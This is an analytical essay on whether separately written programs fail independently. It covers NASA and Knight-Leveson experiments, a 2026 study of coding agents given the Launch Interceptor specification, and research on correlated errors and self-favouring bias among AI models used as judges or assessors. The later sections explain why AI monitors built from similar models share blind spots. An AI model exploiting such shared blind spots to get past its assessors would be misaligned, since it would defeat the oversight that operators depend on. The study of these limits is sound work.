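Vouk and McAllister's formula for back-to-back testing shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose every version contains a fault that makes it fail on a proportion p of inputs, and let γ be the probability that the wrong outputs match when they fail. Each test then reveals the fault with probability p(1 − γ). If p is 0.5% and the wrong outputs never match, about 600 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing a difference. If they match 90% of the time, it takes about 6,000 tests, and if they always match, back-to-back testing can't reveal the fault.

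### Clear text that many programmers got wrong

Some of the most common faults in the NASA programs had nothing to do with unclear wording. The specification explicitly told programmers to keep only 12 bits of each sensor value, and eleven programs failed to do this properly. Judging by the number of separate readers, this would look like a worse problem in the text than the ambiguous isolation rule. The table applies the question about wording to the main faults that Vouk and McAllister list:

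| What the programs did | Versions | What the programmers had to work from | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left values uncomputed for a sensor that had already failed | 15 | Unclear, possibly ambiguous text | Text, with gaps in knowledge |
| Did not cut inputs to 12 bits properly | 11 | An explicit instruction | Programmers |
| Rounded a displayed value incorrectly | 10 | A description of the rounding | Programmers |
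| Called a voting routine in the wrong place or misused its result | 9 | A late change to the requirements | Communication of the change |
| Isolated a sensor after two or three failed comparisons | 7 | Ambiguous text | Text |

Seven programs also crashed when every sensor had failed, six of them because they tried to divide by zero. Any of the teams could have found this by testing that case once. An assessor that shares the designer's habits may also overlook such a fault, but a better specification is not the obvious remedy.

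The 12-bit fault is harder to classify than the table suggests. Vouk and McAllister could not tell whether programmers had misunderstood the instruction or had understood it and failed to carry it out. They classed it as a design fault because they reserved the specification category for faults they could trace directly to errors, omissions or ambiguities in the original English document, but they listed poor communication as a possible secondary cause.

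In all these cases, the researchers judged versions against a "golden" program, a heavily tested reference whose outputs they took as correct. They found, by inspecting code and outputs, that the golden program itself lacked a function. They corrected the program and added five tests for that function. Until then, any version that lacked the same function would have passed.

### Why the published counts differ

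Bishop reports seven similar faults in the NASA experiment, none in more than five versions, while other reports describe faults in 14 or 15 versions. The counts differ mostly because they were taken at different stages of testing. Vouk and McAllister found the fault in 15 versions among programs that had passed only the acceptance tests. After certification, they report, no remaining fault appeared in more than five.

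Walker and Caglayan's list of the later errors supports this. They describe eight conceptual errors, five of which appear in more than one version. The most common, a failure to deal with four failed comparisons, appears in five versions. The errors affect ten of the twenty versions, and the remaining ten match Bishop's count of fault-free versions. Bishop says his table shows faults from development, but his maximum of five versions sharing a fault fits the programs after certification.

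His seven similar faults are therefore probably not the seven that McAllister and colleagues counted, since one of theirs appeared in 14 versions. The difference between 14 and 15 may be because the researchers reclassified one program.

Vouk and McAllister also refer to a different total, about 80 faults instead of 61, but they include eleven that certification missed and later flight simulations uncovered, and they split some problems into several variants. Under both counts, fewer than a fifth of the faults were shared.

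McAllister and colleagues estimated that comparing the versions in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of the faults, which is close to the 54 of 61 that were not shared. Comparing five versions at a time could have detected four of the seven shared faults. That figure probably counts only the faults that any five versions would be certain to expose. Five versions may still often detect the other three. If 14 of 20 versions have a fault, five versions picked at random will include at least one without it 87% of the time.

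An assessment with one designer and one assessor has only two readers of the specification. If a fault appears in 14 of the 20 versions, two versions chosen at random would both contain it 48% of the time.

### How many shared faults the specification explains

Vouk and McAllister sorted the NASA project's similar faults by cause. Of 26 variants, five came mainly from poor communication of the requirements, which included ambiguity, omission and confusing answers to programmers' questions. Ten came mainly from gaps in knowledge and eleven from incomplete analysis. Poor communication was either the main cause or a secondary cause of eleven of the 26.

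However, the five communication faults were unusually widespread. Counting each variant once for every version that contained it gives 101 occurrences, and communication was the main cause of 34. The text and its amendments therefore account for about a fifth of the variants but a third of the occurrences. The second figure is more relevant to a buyer with only one designer and one assessor, because a widespread fault is more likely to affect both. By either measure, the specification was not the main source of shared faults in this experiment.

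By Vouk and McAllister's count, the flight simulations after certification revealed no new specification faults, so the share of such faults fell to zero. At KFK the share had risen, from 12% of all faults to 56% of those that remained. The results probably differ because the NASA programmers received a corrected specification and had their outputs checked against a program that largely followed the intended reading. If so, specification faults remain because the tests are based on the programmer's interpretation or don't cover the relevant passage, not because such faults are inherently hard to remove.

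Bishop, by contrast, writes that the same late NASA programs contained many near-identical design and specification-related faults, largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. Three voting versions had an average failure rate only four times lower than a single version's. Much of the disagreement seems to be about definitions. If a programmer misunderstands clear text, Bishop can call the resulting fault specification-related, while Vouk and McAllister assign it to the programmer. An assessor can repeat the misunderstanding whether or not the text is clear, but rewriting the text is more likely to help when it is unclear.

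Later projects handled questions about the specification more carefully. Coordinators sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. In a UCLA flight-control experiment, two of the 93 faults were shared specification faults. One occurred because text was illegible, and the other because a team did not respond to a change. A later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell had no specification faults after acceptance testing. Its teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 per team in the NASA project, where so many questions could overload the coordinator.

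Bishop's conclusion therefore holds best for early programs written from a loose specification. It holds for PODS, though few of the faults were shared, and probably for KFK. It is too strong for the NASA project. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults in their launch-interceptor programs to design mistakes instead.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wording, because the projects also differed in task, staff and testing. Yoo and Seong (1998) came closer in *Experimental Analysis of Specification Language Impact on NPP Software Diversity*, where they varied the specification language for a nuclear protection program. They concluded that using different languages was effective against common-mode failures. Bishop is more cautious about doing this routinely, since separately written specifications may not describe the same system.

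Bishop found that more formal notation also reduced faults from incompleteness and ambiguity. Vouk and McAllister thought it might have prevented the confusion over isolating sensors, but expected that most of the subtle errors would have remained. A proper test would give new programmers the same task with a better-written specification, which a 2002 repeat of the NASA task partly did.

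## The Launch Interceptor specification, given to students in the 1980s and to coding agents in 2026

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently used a short specification for a missile-defence program. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported how the programs that 27 students wrote from it had failed. In June 2026 Ron and colleagues published the results of giving the same specification to AI coding agents. Knight and Leveson printed the whole specification as an appendix, so anyone can compare a shared fault with the sentence it came from.

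### The task and the students

The program receives between 2 and 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks fifteen conditions. Condition 1 is met if two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length, and others concern circles, angles or the areas of triangles. The program then combines the conditions in pairs, using ANDs and ORs given in the input, and uses the results to reach its decision. It outputs 241 true-or-false values, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these was wrong or the program crashed.

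Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove unexpected ambiguities found in an earlier study at the Research Triangle Institute. *An experiment in software reliability* (Dunham and Pierce, 1986) describes that study, which used a small sample of Launch Interceptor programs. The institute also found that programs computing the same quantity in different orders got slightly different numbers, which made correct programs look faulty. Knight and Leveson therefore supplied a function, REALCOMPARE, that compares two numbers by their six most significant digits, and told the students to use it for every comparison of real numbers. They left all algorithms out of the specification so that students would find their own, a choice they later defended against Avizienis.

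Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They had fifteen worked examples and could email questions. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student, because a single set might have filtered out the common faults that the experiment was meant to find. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program from the earlier study.

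Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. In Knight and Leveson's test, the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

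A Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program, written about 3,000 miles away, failed on all of those inputs too. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment.

Professional experience did not reliably prevent correlated faults either. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* mentions an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience whose faults correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none.

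### What the students got wrong together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They judged that none of these shared faults involved "ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification". They described two of them in enough detail for a reader to check that judgment.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but REALCOMPARE keeps only six digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. Condition 3, for example, is met when three consecutive points form an angle smaller than PI − EPSILON or larger than PI + EPSILON. If EPSILON is 0 and the angle is 3.14109 radians (about 179.97 degrees), the angle is smaller than PI, which is 3.14159 to six digits, so the condition is met. But the cosine of 3.14109 is −0.999999874, which rounds to −1.00000. That is also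 the cosine of 180 degrees, so a program that compares cosines reports that the condition is not met.

This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs. But it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, presumably because the programs calculated the cosine in different ways and went wrong on different borderline inputs. So a shared mistake doesn't always produce many coincident failures.

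The other shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program may need this check before calculating the circle through three points, for instance, because no such circle exists if the points are in line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

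Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a poor understanding of geometry. Both explanations seem right, because nothing in the specification suggests using cosines, and no rewording of "straight line" would remind a programmer that an angle can be 180 degrees.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, then traced each version's failures to the faults that caused them. Different programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical errors, which they took as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated but still produced correlated failures, because certain inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. They also doubted that minor changes in the development environment would do much to reduce such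 faults.

Assessors may get the same special cases wrong as programmers do. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They found this intuitive because the people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

Bishop reports with some reserve the claim that the specification was not at fault, noting that it rested mainly on careful independent review and on the earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 programs and the gold program might contain the same undetected fault. They thought this very unlikely and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion about independence. That is correct, but it does not support the claim that the specification was unambiguous, because the tests would not have revealed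 a misreading shared by all 27 programs and the gold program.

### The same document, given to agents

Ron and colleagues used five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. A coding agent is a tool that lets a language model write and run code, and most of the five can run several models. The study covered 23 combinations of agent and model, with models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification word for word, fifteen worked examples, a ready-made REALCOMPARE and a short instruction about formats. Unlike the students, they could not send anyone questions.

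Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave at least one wrong answer. The Shape of Code notes that agents did not get a chance to fix programs that failed. The 48 programs then ran on one million random inputs, with a newly written Python program as the reference.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
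|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average, but this is a poor basis for comparing agents with people because the test inputs differed. The students' programs ran on inputs that followed what Boeing staff considered a realistic pattern of use. The coordinates were rounded to the nearest 0.1, so three points would sometimes lie exactly in line (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly. If they did not round the coordinates, three points would almost never lie exactly in line, and an agent's program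 could have mishandled 180-degree angles without the tests revealing it.

Most of the predicted 115 coincident failures come from the single worst program, which failed so often that some of its failures would coincide with others by chance. Without that program, about 31 coincident failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but the observed number would still be 429. The excess is even larger within each language. The thirteen Pascal programs would have produced about 3 coincident failures if they had failed independently, but they produced 419.

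The eighteen Python programs and the seventeen Rust programs also produced exactly 419 each. The totals match because many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs had identical failures. In 81 of those 121 pairs the programs were in different languages, and in 87 they were written by different agents.

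The 121 identical pairs among 21 programs are possible only if sixteen programs share one set of failing inputs, which makes 120 pairs, and two others share another set, which makes one more. The published correlations and voting results fit if two further programs, including the worst one, failed on the sixteen's inputs and on others. In that case, eighteen of the 48 programs were wrong on the same 419 inputs, and the remaining ten coincident failures belong to the other pair.

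Nearly all of the headline figure of 429 therefore comes from one mistake, which 18 of the 48 programs made. If a buyer had picked two of the programs at random, one as the design and the other as the standard for judging it, both would have contained this mistake 14% of the time. Only one would have contained it 48% of the time, and comparing outputs could then have exposed the mistake if the tests included a suitable input. Only 419 in a million inputs were suitable, so 200 random tests would have had an 8% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have required more than 7,000 tests.

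All eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests completed the million inputs without a failure, while 18 of the other agents' 37 programs had the common fault. This difference is encouraging for a buyer who can choose an assessor from another family of models, but Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may partly explain it.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a voting group failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers regard these results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

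Much of the average gain comes from the one very bad program, which by itself adds 218 failures to the single-program average. In a triple, the other two programs outvote it on most of its 10,469 failures. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and triples about 123, so voting removes a little under a third of failures instead of two-thirds.

Voting gave good protection against an unusually poor program, since the worst triple failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. It gave little protection against the common mistake. Of the 5,452 triples that failed at all, 5,406 contained at least two of the eighteen affected programs, and each of these failed on all 419 inputs. The remaining 46 contained the other identical pair.

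### Did the specification cause the agents' errors?

Ron and colleagues' own analysis of the faults only weakly supports one of the contributions they list, the finding that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification.

The mistake that eighteen programs shared was in conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met if three points, a given number of places apart in the list, "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Condition 14 applies the same test and also requires that some three points can be contained in or on a circle of a second radius. To check either condition, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

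For some triangles these are the same circle, but for an obtuse triangle they are not. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1):

- The smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The third point lies well inside it.
- The circumcircle has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13, because all three points have to lie on its edge.

If the given radius is 6, the three points fit inside a circle of that radius, so they do not meet condition 9. A program that uses the circumcircle, whose radius is 13, wrongly reports that they do.

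It is hard to see how a careful reader could defend the circumcircle. "Within or on" allows a point to be inside the circle, but a circumcircle passes through all three points. The first step in tracing a shared fault, as described earlier, is to check whether the wording allows the faulty reading. By that standard, this is a mistake about geometry under clear text, and 30 of the 48 programs did not contain it.

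The code supports the same conclusion. Ron and colleagues print part of a Pascal program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The program first checks that no two points are farther apart than the diameter of the given circle, and only then calculates the circumcircle. If the model had thought that the points must lie on the circle, it would have had no reason to include this check, because two points on a circle can never be farther apart than its diameter. The check is useful for testing whether the points fit inside the circle, so the model probably understood the requirement and then used the wrong formula.

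Ron and colleagues identify one real ambiguity, in conditions 3 and 10, which both concern angles. Two rays that meet at a point form two angles that add up to 360 degrees. Knight and Leveson noted this in the specification's glossary and added, "Either can be used in this problem". Without rounding, that is true, because if one angle is smaller than PI − EPSILON, the other is larger than PI + EPSILON by the same amount.

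With REALCOMPARE it is not always true. Let EPSILON be 3 and let the smaller angle be 0.141592 radians:

| Angle used | Value to six digits | Limit to six digits | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.141592 | PI − 3 = 0.141593 | Yes, because the angle is below the limit |
| Larger | 6.14159 | PI + 3 = 6.14159 | No, because the two are equal |

Rounding to six significant digits keeps six decimal places for the small numbers but only five for the large ones, so a difference visible in the first row disappears in the second. Here the rounding makes correct programs disagree, which Knight and Leveson had introduced it to prevent. Their specification therefore still contained a flaw after debugging, although this does not show that the flaw caused any of the common faults in 1986.

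The flaw had little effect in 2026. Ron and colleagues found it in programs written with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can account for at most ten of the 429 coincident failures, because the circle mistake caused the other 419. Those 419 must come from the circle conditions, because Rust programs are among those that share them, and the Rust programs failed on no other conditions. The remaining faults were mostly ordinary errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when condition 7 calls for the distance to the whole line.

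The weaker claim that parts of the specification were hard does hold up. Ron and colleagues' abstract mentions places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous", and the circle conditions were evidently hard. A specification writer who learned that 18 of 48 programs had errors there could add a sentence about obtuse triangles or a worked example, which might well help. But calling every hard passage a weakness in the specification makes it almost impossible to refute the claim that the specification is at fault. It also encourages the buyer to rewrite sentences when the more urgent need may be an assessor who knows geometry.

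### The reference program is also a reader

Writing the reference program required interpreting conditions 3 and 10. Ron and colleagues' reference uses the smaller angle, so the Gemini programs that used the larger one were counted as faulty, even though the glossary expressly permits that choice. Had the reference used the larger angle, those programs would have been correct on these inputs and the programs that used the smaller angle would have failed. The 82 unit tests that Ron and colleagues wrote to validate their reference could not settle which angle was correct, because the expected answers in such tests also depend on which angle the tester has in mind.

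The four students who compared cosines also replaced one quantity with another that is equivalent in exact arithmetic, and rounding then changed the answer. But the condition is about angles, and nothing in the glossary permits using cosines instead. It seems fair to call this a programmer's fault and the other mistake a specification fault, but the two are so alike that I would not expect every analyst to separate them this way.

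The specification's wording shows which reading of the circle conditions is correct. Even if the reference program had used the circumcircle, a person could have found the error by comparing the disputed outputs with the words "within or on".

### Other explanations for failing together

The agents may also have seen this task before. *Assignment #1* (2022) set it as coursework at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and students have posted their solutions publicly on GitHub. One solution, daDevBoat's *Decide*, is based on a 2016 version of the specification adapted by John Regehr and Martin Monperrus, who is also one of the 2026 experimenters. Another, erik-ol's *DECIDE Report*, covers all fifteen conditions.

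If the language models learned from published solutions, a mistake in a popular one could appear in programs written by several companies' models and in several languages. The models would then share a fault that did not come from how they read the specification. A geometry textbook or widely copied circumcircle code could have the same effect. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as a possible confounder, but they did not search published solutions for the circle mistake. A specification that has never been public would be better for measuring misreading.

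The task also makes failures coincide, because its specification is full of the OR logic in which Bishop found error masking. Nearly every condition begins with "There exists at least one set", so it is met if any group of points passes the test. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right output if another group does pass. Bishop's analysis suggests that this masking could make failures coincide ten or a hundred times as often as independence predicts, and he thought the task might be "something of a 'worst case'".

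The 1986 excess was about tenfold, so masking alone could in principle explain a good part of it. Masking is a much less likely explanation for the agents' failures. It might make unrelated mistakes overlap heavily, but sixteen programs would be very unlikely to fail on exactly the same 419 inputs unless they had made the same mistake.

Masking may also explain why few of the agents' programs failed on condition 2, which applies the same circle test to three consecutive points. With 100 points there are 98 such groups, and the circumcircle mistake stays hidden if even one of them is truly too spread out for the circle. Condition 9 uses points spaced apart in the sequence, so there are fewer groups, sometimes only one. The same wrong formula in both conditions could therefore cause failures almost only in condition 9.

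An assessor can use this when designing tests. With five points and one point skipped on each side of the middle, condition 9 applies to a single group, made up of the first, third and fifth points. If those three form the obtuse triangle above and the radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer, because no other group can hide the error. One such test is more useful for finding this error than thousands of random ones, but only an assessor who has worked out the right answer for an obtuse triangle will know that the program is wrong.

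## Testing whether different AI models misread a requirement in the same way

Eighteen of the coding agents' launch programs used the wrong circle, although the wording was clear and at least one of the models had probably understood it. A result like this can look like evidence that AI models misread text alike. But three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence:

- Different models make correlated errors, so when one is wrong, another is wrong more often than chance predicts.
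- Models handle ambiguous text badly, because they settle on one meaning without asking and their work gets worse.
- Different models settle on the same wrong meaning.

There is plenty of evidence that different models make correlated errors, and fairly good evidence that models handle ambiguity badly. There is little direct evidence that different models share misreadings, although this is what a buyer most needs to know about before having one company's model assess another's work.

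### Correlated errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that matched | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
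| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models' wrong answers matched more often when both models were accurate. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair's, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 7 points and higher accuracy added 5.

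Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the rise with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be recorded as sharing an error. The key would account for a larger share of the recorded errors of better models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

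> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 when both are wrong). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Among 130 models, similarity between models of comparable accuracy from different developers was higher for more accurate models.

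Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe a mechanism that would produce this. A judge that relies on its own answer to a question accepts a wrong answer that matches its own and rejects a right one that doesn't, as the assessor in the valve example did.

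Models can fail in the same way without misreading the requirement. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems whose statements were precise and allowed only one correct behaviour. Still, about 66% of the pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one problem, many programs ran out of time because they counted through every value up to a very large number when a single calculation would have been enough. On another, many ran out of memory in the same way. A buyer who saw only the matching failures might have blamed the problem statement.

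Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that voting would bring if failures were independent, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the trend in the multiple-choice studies. They checked their tests against several human-written solutions, so errors in the answer key are less likely to have affected their results. Their tasks and models also differed from those in the multiple-choice studies, so better models may not always share more errors.

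### How much several AI judges add

An assessment may use a panel of AI judges instead of one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, as ten judges. They asked each judge to pick the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. On the 1,133 answer pairs that every judge completed, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206.

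To see what this means, suppose each judge's error has variance v and every two judges' errors have correlation r. The average error of n judges then has variance:

> (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If m judges were independent, their average error would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

> m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

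Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is about 4.9 here.

Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. But they were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the small models given the same kind of prompt.

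The effective number of judges measures how precisely a panel's average can be estimated, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. For a buyer with one designer and one assessor, a more useful figure is the share of the designer's errors that the assessor repeats. If both are wrong at rate p and their errors have correlation r, that share is p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.08 and r = 0.56, it is about 60%, so a strong judge from another company would miss more than half of the designer's errors.

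Pairing a strong model with a small one gave a much lower correlation, about 0.07. But the small model is wrong a third of the time, so by the same kind of calculation it would still repeat about 45% of the strong model's errors. It would also dispute about a third of the strong model's correct choices, compared with 3 or 4% for another strong model. A model can therefore be a poor assessor despite a low correlation.

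Both calculations apply averages over many tasks to a single pair of models. Models can be much more likely to share an error on an ambiguous clause than these averages suggest. If all ten judges misread the clause in the same way, they provide no more information about it than one judge would, whatever their correlation elsewhere.

Misreading may play a larger part in the results of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a study of models that score work against written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. They selected the 84 graded judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven sets of human-scored material. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate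 was 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong score to other work with the same criterion and human score.

On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models also gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the assessor's specification had a gap, and every AI judge filled it with a similar default. They also list other possible causes, namely overly literal reading, habits from similar training data and a reluctance to give top scores, and say they cannot tell the causes apart with their data. Human raters had disagreed with each other about 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

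Two proposed experiments could separate the causes. One would give the model judges the original instructions to raters, and the other would give the judges' criteria to untrained people. If people given the same text as the models also scored too low, the likelier cause would be missing conventions, whereas if only the models did, it would be their training.

### How models treat ambiguous text

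*Clarity Is Not Assumed*, the code-generation study mentioned earlier, tested the effect of ambiguity directly. Yang and colleagues rewrote each of 1,304 programming tasks in four ambiguous ways and had six models write code for both the original and ambiguous versions. The models date from 2023 to January 2025 and include GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. With the ambiguous versions, the share of programs that passed all the tests fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

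GPT-4 accounts for much of that fall. On tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, it lost between 27 and 32 points under each of the four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Such a uniform loss suggests that something besides the ambiguity affected GPT-4, perhaps the format of its answers.

The study also measured how often two programs conflicted, meaning they passed different sets of tests. For programs from several models on 164 BigCodeBench tasks, the conflict rate rose from 51% with the original text to 57% with the ambiguous text. This suggests that ambiguity made the programs differ somewhat more, which would be unlikely if every model had read each ambiguous text the same way.

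But the conflict rate does not show which meaning each model's program implements. Two programs count as agreeing if both are correct, if they share a misreading, or if they fail the same test with different wrong outputs. The study does not report how often different models' programs followed a particular reading. The researchers released the models' raw outputs and the ambiguous requirements, so someone could find out by sorting the programs by the meaning each one implements.

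A model can also misread a requirement the same way every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. One task asks for the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

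When a model wrote several programs for the same task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the programs all behaved the same way and were wrong in just over 10% of cases. When the researchers made the task descriptions deliberately unclear, the figure rose above 50%. Both figures count any error that a model makes every time, so some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than misreadings. The increase is better evidence of misreading, because the intended programs stayed the same. However, the researchers measured each model's agreement with itself, not with other models.

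Models often guess the meaning of an unclear question when they could ask. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions from which the researchers had removed the subject, and the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 34% of cases. Each model's rate was between 32% and 36%, but similar rates do not mean that the models guessed the same missing subject.

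### Direct evidence of shared readings

In the closest direct test, published in *FCP* in November 2026, Shashank gave three language models ten coding tasks, each with a planted conflict, and had each model write tests for its own code. All three models resolved the conflict the same way in nine tasks. If each conflict had two equally likely resolutions and the models chose independently, all three would agree on a given task a quarter of the time. The chance that they would agree on at least nine of ten tasks would be about 3 in 100,000.

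The exception was a checkout function for an online shop. The specification required free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but it also required that adding an item never lower the total. A $49.99 basket cost $54.98 with shipping and a $50 basket cost $50, so no program could satisfy both rules. All three models identified the conflict, and each resolved it differently.

These results only partly reflect misreading. When two rules contradict each other, every program must break one of them. The models may agree because one compromise is plainly more sensible, and competent people might choose it too.

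One of the ten tasks provides stronger evidence. Shashank's method has two language models separately turn each requirement into a formal rule and treats any difference between the rules as a warning. On this task, both rules and all three programs reflected the same unintended reading of an ambiguous phrase, so the method approved three faulty programs. An additional reading of the phrase was needed to expose the problem.

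*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a security review of wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which three agents read the same passage of a specification and all assumed the wrong byte order. The agents came from one model family, so this is weak evidence about different families. A more capable agent that had not seen the others' conversation found the mistake.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. On six of 198 difficult science questions, all four gave the same wrong answer. In one case, they used bond energies to calculate an enthalpy, a measure of heat content, as 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. All four had followed the same convention about units, so an assessor from any of these families would probably have accepted a designer's answer in kilojoules per mole.

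No published study seems to have tested the question fully by giving ambiguous requirements to designers and assessors from several model families and recording how each interpreted them. Sion and April leave open whether an assessor needs only a separate conversation or also a different underlying model. Different models clearly do misread requirements in the same way, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

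### Reasons to expect the same reading, or different ones

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text. If "for three readings" in that text usually means three in a row, several models may learn the same default. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found signs that models can assume a familiar meaning so strongly that they ignore a clarification. It cites earlier work in which models preferred the meanings that were more frequent in training data.

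Common conventions, such as using kilojoules per mole, have a similar effect. They usually help, because the person who wrote the requirement probably follows them too. But when the writer meant something unusual, as the valve's engineers did, the convention leads every reader towards the wrong interpretation.

Training models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer may narrow the range of interpretations further. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence per model and found that, after instruction tuning, most models strongly favoured one interpretation. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as accuracy rose, especially among instruction-tuned models. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with reinforcement learning, the average correlation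 between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Later training may therefore make a model's own answers more consistent without making them more like other models' answers.

Some models also learn from other models' outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second classifier-like judge, Perplexity's Decider, whose training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label artificial examples. The language models they compared it with included another GPT-5.6 model. A buyer who buys models from two companies may still get two that learned from the same model's outputs.

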